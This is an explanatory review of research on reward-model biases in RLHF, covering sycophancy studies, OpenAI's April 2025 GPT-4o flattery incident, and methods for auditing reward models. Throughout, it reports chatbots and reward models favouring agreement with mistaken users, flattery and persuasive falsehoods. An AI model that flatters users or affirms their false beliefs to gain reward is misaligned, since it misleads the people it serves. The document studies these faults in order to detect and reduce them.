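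The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement. The bare correction is a single short sentence, so a preference for length or explanation could account for much of the result. The 45% figure is stronger evidence, because both answers include an explanation. But the test was deliberately severe, since for each misconception the researchers had drawn 4,096 flattering answers and kept the one that another Anthropic reward model scored highest. Some of the hardest claims, such as that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, are also arguable, and the researchers acknowledge that a few may be true.

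Five crowdworkers then chose between the flattering answer and the explained correction for each misconception, making 1,330 judgements. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had told them not to look anything up, and the crowdworkers were not the users who held the beliefs. The experiment therefore measured whether a persuasive falsehood can fool an onlooker, which is ordinary rater error, rather than whether people reward a chatbot for telling them they are right.

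### What selection and training did

Sharma and colleagues measured three forms of sycophancy to see how this reward model affects behaviour. In feedback sycophancy, a chatbot praises a text more when the user says they like it. In answer sycophancy, it shifts its answer towards the user's guess. In mimicry sycophancy, it repeats a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet.

When the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier version of Claude (best-of-N sampling), answer and mimicry sycophancy fell. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same reward model, feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose. Since mimicry fell in one setting and rose in the other, the reward model's effect must also depend on the prompts, the starting policy and the training method. In a separate training run with an older reward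 model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, and mimicry showed no clear trend.

The researchers then placed an extra exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant promises to give them. With it, the same reward model consistently picked less sycophantic answers. The model could evidently distinguish flattery from correction better than it did when scoring answers without the exchange.

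The hardest test used 4,096 answers from a language model told to deceive the user. On the most difficult misconceptions, a perfect judge would have chosen a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because in those cases none of the answers corrected the user. The Claude 2 reward model gave its highest score to a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, it scored a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

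### When a lean in the labels becomes a lean in the policy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a rule for predicting which way training will push. They started from the exact solution for the best policy, in which each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r / β). Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. If the starting policy agrees with probability p, training changes that probability by

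p(1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) / M_all

Each M is the average of exp(r / β) over the starting policy's answers of that kind. Agreement becomes more common exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting policy almost never agrees with the false belief, so its rate of agreement changes little unless the gap in scores is large.

Under a strong KL penalty, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones. If the starting policy agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.24 higher, the gap calculated above, agreement rises to 24% with β = 1 and to 73% with β = 0.1.

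When training optimises the reward harder, average scores can mislead because a few very high scores count for more. Suppose the starting policy agrees half the time and every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, but the tenth is clever flattery and scores 2. Agreeing answers have the lower average, 0.2, and training with β = 1 cuts agreement from 50% to 38%. With β = 0.1, training raises agreement to more than 99%. Best-of-N shows the same pattern, since choosing the better of two answers reduces agreement to 30%, while choosing the best of a hundred raises it to 99%. A developer who tested only light training would conclude that this reward model discourages sycophancy.

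The gap in scores comes only from labels on comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each such pair, let P be the chance that a rater picks the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), over all these pairs. If the Bradley-Terry rule describes the raters correctly and labels are unlimited, the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average exactly when the average log-odds is positive. If the rule fits the raters only roughly, the same conclusion holds when the average log-odds is large enough compared with the error.

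A few excellent corrections in the training data can outweigh a mild, widespread preference for agreement, because the average log-odds can favour corrections even when a simple count of choices favours agreement. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine corrections in ten, but only 1% of the time against the tenth because it is so clear. They choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward model gives corrections a slightly higher average score.

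One audit tested public reward models on prompts that combined a factual question with either a user's wrong guess or a user's objection to a correct answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and the reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. This happened slightly more often with objections such as "Are you sure?" than with tentative guesses.

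They then tested the prediction by applying best-of-N to new answers from a different language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the others, which supports the theory. The reward models favoured agreement on 30% to 40% of prompts and correction on most, so whether sycophancy rises overall depends on the mix of prompts and the size of the gaps in reward. That 30% to 40% comes from answers written on instruction, half of them to agree with the user, and a policy's own answers may divide very differently.

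The same paper conjectures that labels favour agreement most when people judge answers to their own prompts, because they may believe the mistakes in those prompts and prefer answers that match their beliefs. Independent raters would share those mistaken beliefs less often, so their labels should produce less sycophantic reward models. The researchers did not test this.

### Recent reward models and wrong suggestions

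Fein and colleagues tested whether their five reward models favoured agreement with the user. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct option highest when the user made no suggestion. They then added a suggestion to the prompt, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and recorded how often the model favoured the suggested option.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a correct suggestion |
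|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Ideally the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. DeBERTa had ranked the correct answer first on all these questions, but did so only 60% of the time after the user suggested that answer. A preference for agreement can't explain this drop, so any added text seems to change its ranking. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost always kept the correct answer first when the user suggested it, so its 58% in the first column is much clearer evidence of deference than DeBERTa's figure.

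AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B are both built on Llama 3.1 8B, but the first favoured agreement with users' wrong suggestions almost twice as often, so differences in reward-model training probably matter a good deal. Size may matter too, since the two Skywork-Qwen models had the same training procedure and the larger one favoured agreement with wrong suggestions less often and with correct ones more often.

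These rates come from questions with a definite answer and suggestions made without supporting argument. They do not show how a reward model would score replies to a user who describes a quarrel with a friend and asks who was right.

### When agreement is right

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined such cases along with factual ones. They point out that agreeing with a correct claim is helpful, so a general preference for agreeable answers is not necessarily a preference for sycophancy. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and rate each answer's agreeableness from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit endorsement). The model's verdicts on whether an answer had agreed inappropriately matched people's on 92% of examples in one check and 93% in another.

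The team applied this grader to Anthropic's published comparisons (HH-RLHF), to votes from Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a dataset meant to capture diverse values, with choices from people in five countries.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
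| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Much of this margin came from claims where agreeing with the user was right. The next table breaks down some of the results by the kind of claim the user made, with margins in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
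| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement nearly disappears when the moral claim is invalid, as a developer would want. In Chatbot Arena, the preference is stronger for invalid claims than for valid ones. Some of the smaller figures are uncertain because the team reported any group with more than 100 comparisons, and in a group close to that minimum, chance alone could move the margin by more than ten points. Community Alignment may therefore have no preference despite its margin of −2.3, but chance is unlikely to explain the +23.4.

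Chatbot Arena's result fits the conjecture that labels lean most towards agreement when people judge answers to their own messages, as its voters do. But the datasets also differ in their users, topics and instructions. The answers compared on Chatbot Arena usually come from two different language models, and a more agreeable model may also have written better answers. Unlike the regression by Sharma and colleagues, these margins do not control for other qualities of the answers.

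Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that raters prefer flattery. However, they trained no reward models on these datasets, and they note that sound labels could still teach a reward model to favour agreement with users who are wrong. If most users' claims in the training data are valid, raters can reward agreement for good reasons, and the model can learn to reward agreement itself. This is the same fault as counting references instead of checking accuracy, and more careful raters would not prevent it.

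### Agreement in written rubrics

Replacing raters with a rubric grader doesn't necessarily remove the problem, because the rubric may also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

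The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a model agree inappropriately with users. For each value, they wrote one rubric that rewarded it and one that rewarded its opposite. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, on each of the 40 rubrics. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of test prompts, compared with 36.93% for the copies trained on the opposites and 37.89% for a copy trained with a neutral rubric.

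The difference of about three points is small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and was still growing. It was 0.3 points after ten steps and 1.7 after 500. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at 6 points. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. So the experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can increase sycophancy, but not how often companies' rubrics do.

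### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released chatbot involved a change in the mix of rewards. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

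OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. These include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

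A combined reward can start to favour flattery without any change in the primary signal, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above flattery, and the thumbs signal scores flattery 2 points above the correction. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the correction scores 0.4 points higher overall. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, flattery scores 0.2 points higher. An audit of either signal alone would give the same result before and after the change.

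The company's checks before release had three weaknesses:

- Its standard tests looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. The measures used in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so the trial was likely to approve of the same behaviour that the new reward had encouraged.
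- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the favourable results from users.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Users who press thumbs-up often do so before learning whether the advice was any good. The company said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block a release over behavioural problems even when the trial results looked good.

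Both accounts come from OpenAI, and neither includes an experiment that removes only the thumbs signal. They show that what users approve of in the moment can differ from what a developer intends, since OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy. The primary reward signal had apparently discouraged it too, so learned or written rewards do not always favour flattery.

### How much comes from raters

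Some sycophancy appears before any reward model is involved. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that in Google's PaLM models, agreement with users' opinions rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter version to the 62-billion version, and by another 10.0% from there to the 540-billion version. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of following instructions, raised it further. Other researchers have found little or no sycophancy in models without this later training.

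Yao and colleagues explain part of the conflict by separating a model's tendency to follow claims in the prompt from its tendency to give way when a user objects. They tested 13 versions of open language models at different stages of training, from the base model, which has learned only to predict text, to the released chatbot. Every base model already shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from someone described as unreliable. When a user objected to an answer without giving a reason, the base models largely kept to it, while every later version abandoned correct answers more often.

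Two of those later versions had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. Raters' comparisons therefore can't be the only cause of giving way to the user, at least in those two models. They could still be an indirect cause, since developers often take example answers from existing chatbots, which may have learned to give way through RLHF.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that much deference to false claims has little to do with seeking approval. They tested two models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two from OpenAI (the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) on questions that each model could answer correctly. The models adopted a wrong answer more often when the prompt attributed it to an expert or a reference work than when the user proposed it. The models also deferred to the user about as much when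 only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would see it.

These results are evidence against the idea that the models adjust their answers to please whoever is watching. They are weaker evidence about why the models came to agree with users, because a policy rewarded for agreement might keep agreeing no matter who was watching. Raters could also have taught the models to generally trust whatever a prompt contains.

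Reward models may show the same deference, since developers build them from language models. If a base model already tends to treat claims in a prompt as true, a reward model built on it could score the user's suggestion higher even if raters had no such preference. The test by Fein and colleagues can't separate this effect from a bias learned from labels.

Information about the user also affects how often a chatbot agrees. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile matching the user's personality and views just before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The profiles were artificial and unusually clear, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. Without a profile, the rate ranged from 0.18% to 48% across models,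 so some developers have almost eliminated the behaviour on this test, whatever their raters preferred.

None of these studies measures how much each source contributes to sycophancy. The evidence that raters generally prefer agreement is weak, and much of that preference is reasonable. The evidence is stronger that raters accept persuasive falsehoods, and that users reward agreement in some settings, such as moral questions on Chatbot Arena. Reward models clearly favour agreement with mistaken users on a substantial minority of factual questions, and in some cases on a majority. The cause could be the labels, how the reward model generalised from them, or the underlying language model.

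To separate these causes, researchers could train two reward models from the same language model, one on ordinary labels and the other on a subset of labels in which agreement with the user does not predict the rater's choice. If both models equally often favoured answers that agree with a user's wrong suggestion, the preference for agreement would have come from the language model and not from the raters.

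## Searching for faults nobody suspected

Each audit described so far tested for a suspected bias, such as a preference for length, confidence or agreement with the user. A reward model may also favour features that nobody would think to test. To find these, researchers have had language models guess at faults and check the guesses, turned a reward model's choices into written criteria, scored every possible one-word answer, and examined what happens inside the network.

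### Guessing and checking by machine

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used a language model to guess which features a reward model might wrongly favor. They count a feature as a fault if adding it to an answer raises the reward model's score on average, but a separate judge chooses the version with the feature less than half the time. The judge is another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, used in place of people because asking them about hundreds of features would cost too much.

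The researchers listed 20 topics, such as Python debugging, the meaning of dreams and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and had language models generate user prompts on each. Six open language models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model then read groups of answers with their scores and proposed features that seemed to go with high scores. The researchers did not mention faults in reward models in its instructions, because they did not want it to repeat the ones already in the literature.

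A rewriting model then added each proposed feature to sampled answers, producing matched pairs. The program kept the features that best combined a high reward with a low rating from the judge, asked for variations on them, and tested those, for five rounds. It rechecked the remaining features with rewriting models from three companies, since three models are less likely to make the same accidental change. Finally, the researchers removed near-duplicates and any feature they did not consider undesirable.

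They ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that led RewardBench 2 at the time. The search produced 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics. On a fresh set of prompts, 10 of the 17 had a statistically significant effect on both the reward model and the judge. The table shows six of the ten, with ranges across the three rewriting models.

| Feature added to the answer | Topic of the prompt | Change in score | Judge chose the version with the feature |
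|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Opinions on politics | +1.0 to +1.3 | 2% |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official | Events that never happened | +1.1 to +1.3 | 8–18% |
| Claim to learn continuously from conversations | The chatbot's consciousness | +0.6 to +1.0 | 11–12% |
| Advice to see a mental-health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.5 to +3.2 | 17–26% |
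| Encouragement to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | −0.2 to +2.1 | 11–55% |
| Common mistakes that get people caught | Unethical behaviour | +0.1 to +1.9 | 21–57% |

The last two rows depend heavily on which model did the rewriting, so they are weaker findings than the first four.

The unsourced quotations led Wang and colleagues to run a broader test, in which they had the rewriting models add specific false details about the invented event that weren't obviously wrong. The reward score rose by 2.5 points on average, but the judge chose the version with the false details only 16% of the time. The researchers suggest that reward models may therefore be one reason chatbots learn to sound more convincing during RLHF, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

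The search found the triple spaces almost by accident. One sampled answer contained a typing error, so the language model proposed typing errors as a feature. The reward model penalised those slightly, but the search kept the idea and varied it to repeated words, then extra spaces, then triple spaces. When the researchers tried triple spaces on all 20 topics, the average change in score ranged from +2.4 for conspiracy theories to −3.7 for workplace emails. It was positive for 13 topics and negative for seven. The average over all 20 was less than 0.1, so an audit that mixed the topics together would have suggested that spacing had no effect on the score.

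Some of the other results may have arisen simply because the reward model favoured almost any extra sentence. In several of the published examples, the original answer is a bare refusal, such as "I can't help with that", and the rewrite adds a sentence to it. The rewriting models had instructions to keep the length about the same, but adding a sentence to a five-word answer at least doubles its length. Comparing each rewrite with one that adds a harmless sentence of the same length would settle this. The objection does not apply to triple spaces, which add no words.

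### A language model in place of people

Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as the judge is capable, because the faults are plainly undesirable, and they publish randomly chosen examples so that readers can check. Their argument is convincing for triple spaces, but less so for the advice to see a mental-health professional, which some developers want their chatbots to give. In such a case, the search has found a disagreement between the reward model and the judge, and either could be closer to what people want.

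A fault that the judge shares with the reward model produces no disagreement, so the search cannot find it. If both accept a confident falsehood, it never becomes a candidate. The same worry arose with *SEAL*, where GPT-4 and the reward model may have learned the same standard of helpfulness. People could have checked the final results with a modest 3,000 judgements, assuming 100 pairs for each of the ten features and three people for each pair, as in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

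The definition also excludes features that are merely pointless. Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised the score by about 0.9, whichever of the three models did the rewriting, but the judge chose each version half the time, so it did not count as a fault. A policy trained on that reward would probably end many answers this way.

To test what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted artificial preferences in a reward model for features such as headings, lists and openings like "Certainly". The language model was most likely to propose the right feature when many of the sampled answers had it and many did not. It could not identify a feature that never appeared in them. Repeated variation partly makes up for this, since it led to triple spaces, which none of the sampled answers had. With 320 candidates for each method, five rounds of variation found more and stronger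 faults than proposing all the candidates at the start. However, the researchers ran each method only once, and only 7 of the 20 topics yielded any candidates in the main search, so other faults probably remain.

### Learning from the checks

Wang's team used the results of each check only to steer the search. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses such results to train its explainer, a small language model that reads two answers ranked by a reward model and proposes reasons for the ranking. A rewriting model then adds the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the lower score rises and the higher one falls, the explanation passes, and training makes the explainer more likely to produce similar ones.

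After this training, between 38% and 48% of the explanations passed both checks, depending on the reward model and the explainer. Without the training, 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed. More than half of the trained explainers' explanations still failed, even though each was meant to explain a ranking the reward model had actually made, so a plausible explanation of why one answer scored higher is weak evidence until someone has tested it.

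He and colleagues identified six possible faults from 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. Five resemble faults that researchers already suspected: padding, polished wording, forceful wording, repeating the user's details, and straying into related topics. The sixth is invented precision about uncertainty. In their example, a user asks what accuracy to expect from an updated model, and the answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence", a figure that nothing in the question supports. The overlap with earlier work may be partly due to the explainer's training data, which included pairs that other researchers had made to study known faults.

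Other methods look for individual failures without using descriptions. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model's scores to steer a language model towards answers that are as good or as bad as before but get the wrong score. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search that works on existing pairs of answers. It calculates which words affect each score most, has GPT-4o replace them with synonyms, and repeats until the worse answer scores higher.

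A successful search shows that the reward model's ranking was fragile, but not which rule the model follows. It is also weak evidence of how often the model makes errors on ordinary answers, because the search continues until it finds one.

### Turning scores into written criteria

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenAI's method for describing a reward model's preferences as a whole, called ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization). It trains a language model to write a rubric that reproduces the reward model's choices. The language model writes many candidate rubrics, and a second language model, the judge, uses each one to compare pairs of answers. A rubric earns more reward the more closely the judge agrees with the reward model, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to write more rubrics like the successful ones. That model's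 instructions also change during training to include lessons from earlier attempts.

The rubric should lead the judge to match the reward model's probabilities, not just its preferred answers. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a 69% chance of being preferred. A rubric that leads the judge to the same 69% has no penalty. One that makes the judge 95% sure of A has a penalty of 0.34, slightly more than the 0.30 for a rubric that makes the judge favour B by 69 to 31. A good rubric therefore has to convey both which qualities count and how much each one counts.

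Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models. One had learned from the choices of people similar to ChatGPT's general users, and the other from experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. The rubrics differ in several ways:

| | General users' reward model | Experts' reward model |
|---|---|---|
| First priority | Relevance, then usable content such as code, lists and steps | Exactly what the user asked for, with few extras |
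| Accuracy | Fourth of eight criteria; usable content is "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" | Second of six criteria; invented details lose marks |
| The user's premise | Accept it rather than question it | Ask one specific question when something important is unclear |
| Tone | Warm, confident, affirming | Natural, without approval that doesn't fit the context |
| Caution | May lose marks, as may refusing to guess | Short refusals, under 60 words |

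The general users' rubric describes a reward model that would train a chatbot to agree, sound sure and deliver something, even if some of it is wrong. The post compares this risk to the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. The experts' rubric is much closer to what OpenAI says it wants, which is unsurprising because the experts knew its policies.

The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so taste may not be the only cause of the contrast. If general users asked for lists and code more often, that could have led their reward model to favour concrete content more. The experts' rubric is also inconsistent, since one part requires the answer to be in the user's language while another allows the wrong language if the writing is fluent. Either the reward model has this strange preference, or the rubric describes its preference badly.

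On new comparisons from the general users, the best rubrics reached about 76% accuracy when ARGO had trained on the reward model's choices, and about 64% when it had trained on the users' choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in the users' choices and so gives ARGO a clearer signal. They do not specify whose choices they used to measure accuracy. If they used the reward model's choices for both figures, as in the main experiment, the rubrics learned from those choices had an obvious advantage.

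At 76% agreement, about a quarter of the choices still go against the rubric, and guessing would match half. The rubric may also agree with the reward model for the wrong reasons. If concrete answers in the sample tend to be longer, a rubric that rewards concreteness can reproduce the choices of a reward model that only rewards length. The judge also has its own preferences, and could agree with the reward model on many pairs without the rubric. Testing individual lines of the rubric with matched pairs would show which lines describe something that changes the score.

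Another experiment used a reward model for web pages, trained on raters' comparisons of how pages looked. ARGO's rubric gave the most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In the published example, the reward model scored a page with broken buttons above another page because its layout was stronger. The raters had judged appearance, so they may have followed their instructions, and the reward model may have learned their choices correctly. But a chatbot trained on its scores to build web pages would produce attractive pages that might not work.

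Sodhi and colleagues conclude that "human preferences are not automatically human intent". The web-page example supports this more directly than the comparison of the two groups, because people who ask for a button want one that works. They acknowledge that a single rubric may be too coarse for uses as different as sales reports and legal documents. They also say it is unclear whether removing a line from a rubric would reliably remove the behaviour from a chatbot trained on that rubric.

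### Scoring every one-word answer

A sample of answers, however large, can miss the one that scores highest. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoid this by limiting answers to one token, so that they can score every possible answer. Each language model has a fixed list of tokens, about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2. The researchers gave ten open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token on its list as the answer.

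One small Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to words including "Hitler" and "murderers". The word "blacks" ranked not far above those. When the question asked for the best thing, scores varied more with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, though in only five of the ten models. Christian and colleagues compare this to framing effects in people. They suggest that asking raters only for the better answer, and never the worse one, may leave reward models less able to distinguish among harmful answers.

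Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. For "the best thing ever", this held in all ten models, but it remained significant in only two after the researchers adjusted for common words being more positive. For "the worst thing ever", the same adjustment raised the number of models from seven to eight. This pattern would make sense as a leftover from the original language model, which had learned to predict common words.

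The researchers compared the scores with human judgements from EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. It had 1.8 million comparisons of about 7,500 items from Wikipedia. The rank correlation between the website's users and a reward model averaged 0.29, so, ignoring ties, they put two items in the same order just under 65% of the time. Two reward models agreed just under 78% of the time.

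Some of the gaps are easy to excuse. The website's users ranked "Universe" first and the reward models placed it 320th on average, but it has no correct rank. The largest gaps were more troubling. The users ranked "Black people" around 203rd, while the reward models ranked it around 6,591st. Christian and colleagues suspect a side effect of training for harmlessness. Names of groups often appear in offensive text, so giving the name itself a low score can reduce the risk of such text but also devalue the group. A search over slightly longer answers was consistent with this explanation, since answers containing the word "Jews" were among the lowest-scoring for both the greatest and the worst thing.

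The website's users are not a representative sample, and they could see pictures and extra context. Raters rarely compare one-word answers, so these scores are also for text very unlike what the reward models were trained on. A low score for a group's name alone does not show that a reward model would mark down a factual paragraph about that group. An auditor would have to test such paragraphs, for instance by changing only the group they mention.

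### Values that come from the language model

The one-word scores also differed between two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences. The one built on Gemma scored "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the underlying language model caused the difference.

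They used a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("family", "friends"). Across ten reward models and 54 versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as it should if the rankings reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words. The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

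The language models already differed in the same way before anyone turned them into reward models. Llama gave relatively higher probability to agency words and Gemma to communion words, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the earlier versions trained only to predict text. Christian and colleagues also calculated what reward would turn Gemma into Llama, using the relation between rewards and changes in probability that Rafailov and colleagues had derived. They gave more weight to tokens that at least one of the models was likely to produce, because junk tokens with tiny probabilities would otherwise dominate the result. "Freedom" had the highest implied reward of any token, and "Love" was near the bottom. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tried.

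To separate the effect of the language model from that of the labels, the researchers then trained reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. With about 100,000 from a different collection, it largely closed. But reward models built on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly even after more than 630,000, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text.

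Both reward models had the same labels, so the raters cannot have caused the difference between them. This is direct evidence against the third premise, that a reward model learns only the reasons for the choices. Where the labels contain little information about a question, the language model's existing tendencies influence the reward model's scores instead. The same mechanism could explain some of the deference to users described in the previous section, although these experiments did not test this.

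The size of the practical effect is less certain. The study measured scores for single words, not the behaviour of chatbots trained on those scores, and nobody knows whether raters would have preferred "love" or "freedom". But a developer who chooses Llama over Gemma for its speed or price is also choosing between these tendencies, probably without knowing it.

### Looking inside the network

All the methods so far look only at the text that goes into the reward model and the score that comes out. Researchers with a copy of the network can also examine its activations, the thousands of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes the text. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because the network represents many ideas as overlapping patterns across the same numbers.

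A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. It first converts a list of activations h into a much longer list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original list from those few features. Training minimises

(difference between h and the rebuilt h)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term keeps the rebuilt activations accurate, and the second, weighted by λ, keeps the number of active features small. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages where it is strongest. They test whether it affects the score by setting the feature to zero and scoring the answer again.

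Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for unsuspected faults in a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's published comparisons. They extracted 32,000 features from each of six layers and looked for those that most influenced 2,000 comparisons where the two scores were furthest apart. Some features made sense, such as one for staying on topic, but others were crude. Web addresses lowered the score, as did "I don't know". Adding "Thank you. No problem!" could raise an answer's score a lot, as could telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake. Setting the relevant features to zero usually removed only part of these effects, so the features did not fully account for the scores.

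A reader of the post searched Anthropic's data to find out why the reward model penalized web addresses. When only one answer in a pair contained a secure web address, raters had rejected that answer 940 times and chosen it 199 times. For "I don't know", the figures were 230 and 165. The reward model had apparently learned a real pattern in the labels and applied it too broadly. For example, raters may have rejected invented addresses without objecting to real ones.

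Another reader asked whether the autoencoder had been necessary, since a developer could read high-scoring answers, notice the thanks and test the idea directly. Riggs replied that features help an auditor come up with ideas, and also show when an edit has accidentally changed something else that affects the score. Wang and colleagues report that their early attempts to use sparse autoencoders to find faults were less fruitful than searching with a language model. The reward model in the post was also small, old and poor at separating good answers from bad ones, and Riggs doubted that ChatGPT's reward model would have the same faults.

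Later work uses the technique more narrowly. *SAFER* (2025) selects features that differ strongly between chosen and rejected answers in safety data, then has GPT-4o rate how relevant each is to safety and keeps those with the top rating. GPT-4o's ratings could be wrong, so a test on the reward model's scores has to confirm them. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that an auditor can trace each score to a small number of features.

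*Preference Instability in Reward Models* trains a small classifier on features to detect when someone has altered a pair of answers to reverse the ranking. This classifier did much better than one trained on the raw activations. But because it learns from examples of altered pairs, it is best suited to kinds of tampering that somebody has already thought of.

### Whether named sub-scores deserve their names

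Some reward models are designed to be readable by scoring qualities such as accuracy, clarity and safety separately and then combining the scores. An auditor could then see that an answer got a high overall score because it was clear, despite a low score for accuracy. This only works if each score measures the quality it is named after.

Ordinary comparisons are a poor way to check whether a score measures the quality it is named after. A score that tracks only a correlate of accuracy can still pick out the better answers, and a score that measures accuracy well will look useless on comparisons where both answers are accurate and the raters chose the more polite one. A sound test uses matched pairs of answers that differ in one quality, and checks that the score named after that quality changes more than the other scores.

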